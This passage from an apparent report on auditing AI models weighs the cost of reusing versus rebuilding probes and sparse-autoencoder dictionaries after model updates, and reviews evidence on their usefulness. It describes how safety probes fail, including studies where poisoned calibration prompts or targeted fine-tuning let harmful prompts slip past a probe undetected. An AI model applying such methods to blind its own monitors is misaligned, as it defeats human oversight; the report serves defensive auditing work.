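Suppose $R$ = 100, $K$ = 2, $A$ = 5, $q$ = 0.6 and $p$ = 0.2. The cost is 2 + 3 + 20 = 25, compared with 100 for rebuilding everything. Rebuilding accounts for 20 of the 25, so halving $p$ would save 10, while halving the cost of adapting would save only 1.5.

The shares have to be measured by cost, not by the number of tools. Suppose an auditor has nine probes that cost 1 each to rebuild and a dictionary that costs 91. If the auditor rebuilds only the dictionary, $p$ is 0.91, even though the dictionary is just one of ten tools. A tool that the auditor tries to adapt and then has to rebuild counts towards both shares.

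With these prices, and if every tool needs either adapting or rebuilding, reuse is cheaper until $p$ reaches about 98%. The more serious objection is that old tools may miss something. Let $m$ be the extra probability that an audit with reused tools misses a harmful behaviour, and $H$ the loss if it does. Reuse then pays only if

$$mH < R - C.$$

In the example, the added expected loss has to stay below 75. If missing the behaviour would cost 5,000, or 50 times as much as a full rebuild, reuse stops paying once $m$ exceeds 1.5%. The limit changes with the size of the update. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

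| Update | $q$ | $p$ | Cost | Saving | Highest $m$ at which reuse pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantisation | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 1.95% |
| Light fine-tuning | 0.4 | 0.05 | 9 | 91 | 1.82% |
| The example above | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 | 75 | 1.50% |
| Major new version | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 0.91% |
| New training run | 0.1 | 0.9 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 0.15% |

A larger update reduces the savings from reuse and probably also raises $m$, because it is more likely to add behaviour that the old tools can't show. As updates get larger, the case for reuse therefore weakens faster than it would if only direct costs mattered.

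$m$ is the extra risk of missing a behaviour when an auditor reuses old tools instead of building new ones, which also miss things. If old tools would miss a behaviour 10% of the time and new ones 9%, $m$ is 1 percentage point. Nobody has measured this difference for a real release, so an auditor has to estimate it. The auditor can still use the formula to find how small $m$ would have to be to justify reuse.

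It can also show when searching for new behaviour is worth the cost. Suppose $m$ is 2% in the example with $H$ = 5,000. The expected loss is then 100, which raises the total cost of reuse to 125, more than a full rebuild. If training a crosscoder costs 10 and halves $m$, the total falls to 25 + 10 + 50 = 85, making reuse cheaper than a rebuild again.

Engineers who run ordinary predictive models, such as fraud detectors, face a similar choice. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) proposes an algorithm that weighs the cost of retraining a model against the cost of keeping a stale one. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds up both costs over a fixed period. This approach also suits auditors, because a tool rebuilt now may save work at several later releases.

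Retraining also takes time, and *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the stale model keeps making predictions until its replacement is ready. This gives auditors a reason to make quick repairs even to tools that are due for a rebuild. A probe with a reset threshold can be running again in minutes, while training the full suite of dictionaries in the earlier 60-layer example would take twelve days on 60 GPUs.

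### Rebuilding on a schedule

An auditor could rebuild only the tools that fail, or rebuild all of them at regular intervals. Companies often retrain ordinary predictive models at regular intervals. *When to Retrain* attributes this partly to a lack of evidence about when more sophisticated approaches work better.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) reports a small test of the two approaches in a simulated environment where a model drifted over time. For the same number of retrainings, a system that retrained when its errors rose made smaller errors than one that retrained at fixed intervals.

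That result applies less well to dictionaries, because the first system could detect its own errors. A dictionary that lacks a feature for a rare new behaviour may pass every test, so nothing triggers a rebuild. Rebuilding on a schedule protects against such failures.

Small changes can also build up, as they did over five generations of updates in Gupte and colleagues' study. But those updates trained the model only on model-written text, which is unusually harmful, and nobody has tested whether errors accumulate over a long chain of warm starts between ordinary releases.

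The arguments against rebuilding dictionaries on a schedule are cost and the loss of comparability between releases. Only 30% of features recurred across seeds in the large Llama dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations and not a complete list of the features the model uses. This also supports occasional rebuilding, since a second dictionary divides the activations differently and may reveal something the first one missed.

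The loss of comparability may be less serious than the 30% figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare words or patterns of characters. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger still can't dismiss them, because the trigger may be one of those rare patterns.

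A reasonable compromise is to keep updating the old dictionary for comparisons and train a second one from scratch every few releases. At the handover, the auditor can run both on the same text and the same model, match features that activate together, and test the old labels on the new features. With the illustrative costs above, updating the tools at every release and also rebuilding them at every $n$th release costs an average of

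$$25 + \frac{100}{n}$$

per release. This comes to 50 if the auditor rebuilds at every fourth release and 35 at every tenth. At the pace Google reached in autumn 2026, every fourth release would mean a rebuild about every seven weeks. It may make more sense to base the schedule on the amount of training since the last rebuild, as several small updates can change a model less than one large one. No experiment has established the best interval.

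### What to keep from each release

Most of the checks and repairs compare the new model with the old one, so they depend on what the auditor saved.

| Keep | Use at the next release |
|---|---|
| Old model weights, tokenizer and chat template | Pairing activations, fitting maps, comparing models |
| Tools, with their labels, thresholds, layers and training settings | Repeating tests, warm starts and null-step controls |
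| General and task-specific prompts | Running both models on the same text |
| Labelled validation sets | Measuring AUC and missed cases, refitting probes |
| Benign calibration prompts and their scores | Measuring false positives, resetting thresholds |
| A secret set of harmful prompts in each category | Detecting tampering |

Keeping the old weights lets the auditor add new prompts later, and the weights can take up less space than saved activations. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters occupies 2 terabytes, whereas Goodfire's activations from one layer of such a model took up 33 terabytes.

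The auditor needs the benign prompts themselves, because their old scores can't show how the updated model will process them. The prompts should also come from the traffic that the probe will monitor. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors with thresholds set to give 5% false positives on curated prompts. On real users' prompts, one detector's false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the rates back near 5% but made some kinds of attack harder to catch.

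*Train Once, Transfer Where?* reports the same problem with benign prompts from another dataset. When the researchers instead used half of the 250 safe XSTest prompts to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate on the other half averaged about 5%. They note that this would happen with any scoring method, even a useless one. Hitting the target false-positive rate is therefore no evidence that a probe still works, so the auditor also needs to test it on labelled harmful prompts.

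The calibration set also needs protection from tampering. Suppose an auditor sets a threshold to flag 1% of 1,000 benign prompts, and an attacker adds ten harmful prompts that score higher than all the others. Those ten account for the whole 1%, so the new threshold is above every benign prompt's score. When Shire and Kim tried this, the reset probes caught only 0.6–1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35–72% after a reset on clean data.

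Someone who controls the update can do subtler damage. Shire and Kim fine-tuned models to hide one category of harmful prompt from a probe while barely changing the probe's overall scores. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack worked in three of five runs, and neither the AUC check nor the false-positive estimate detected it. A separate set of labelled harmful prompts covering all three categories exposed every successful attack. But they designed this check after seeing the attack, and nobody tried to evade it. Such a set protects only the categories it covers, and only while the attacker doesn't know what is in it.

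### Are dictionaries worth building at all?

The comparison between 25 and 100 assumes that the full set of tools is worth having. Dictionaries account for most of the expense, and several studies suggest that simpler tools perform some of the same tasks better.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes that read dictionary features with ordinary probes that read raw activations. They used 113 classification datasets and two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They then repeated the selection with dictionary-based probes among the candidates and checked whether the test AUC improved.

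With plenty of balanced training data, the selection procedure chose a dictionary-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The dictionaries didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation data can't identify the best method when labels are wrong or test prompts are altered, and in those cases ordinary logistic regression did better on average than the dictionary-based probes. One feature, for the phrase "living room", had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French.

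The results depended considerably on the baseline. Dictionary-based probes that read every token beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read every token.

Smith and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they used dictionaries to detect harmful requests hidden by jailbreaks. Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. Probes that used about 20 dictionary features worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on new ones, and fine-tuning the dictionaries on chats closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made basic research on dictionaries a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. Google DeepMind still released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025.

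*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raises a different doubt, about whether the standard tests can identify a good dictionary. The researchers trained dictionaries whose directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points, and compared them with normal ones:

| Test | Nearly random directions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
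| Classification from a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A "nearly random" direction can still reflect learning, since it can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point and 0.6 with a meaningful direction. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current tests, not a judgment of dictionaries.

Their test on artificial data is more worrying for audits. It used 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of four dictionary designs found only 7–9% of them, nearly all common ones, despite explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43%. Real features may be easier or harder to find, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a good reconstruction score means the dictionary contains a rare and dangerous feature.

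*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, on reconstruction and automated labelling, dictionaries trained on language models with random weights often scored about as well as those for trained models. Passing these tests on a new release is therefore weak evidence that an old dictionary still works. A nearly random dictionary for a small model takes about 12 A100-hours to produce and is a useful comparison, since any test it also passes is weak evidence for the old one.

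The main reply to these objections is that most of them concern detecting or changing something the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are better suited to discovering things nobody thought to look for. Someone has to suspect sarcasm before building a probe for it, whereas a dictionary provides a list of candidates. They cite a comparison of two OLMo 2 models where dictionary features showed that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is an example closer to safety auditing.

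Discovery can also tolerate more errors than monitoring. If a feature suggests that a model has become more sarcastic, the auditor can check by having the model's answers graded by people or another model. The check will show whether the feature sometimes activates on the wrong text, whereas a monitor that relies on the same feature would make mistakes. A slightly stale dictionary may therefore still be good enough to search for changes, even if no longer reliable enough for monitoring.

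But dictionaries haven't clearly beaten simpler methods at discovery either. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary feature for ungrammatical text to find many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but later found that an ordinary probe could identify these errors too. Smith and colleagues used dictionaries to find formatting differences that had made harmful and harmless prompts too easy to tell apart, but think they could have found these differences without dictionaries, given more time. Peng and colleagues accept that someone who mainly needs to detect or steer known behaviours may see little reason to invest in dictionaries.

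An auditor can combine the two approaches by using probes for every behaviour they can name and keeping a few dictionaries to search for others. In the 60-layer example, covering only three layers would cut the base model's suite from 720 dictionaries to 36. The auditor would be more likely to miss behaviour that appears only in other layers, but rebuilding the dictionaries for every major release would take much less compute.
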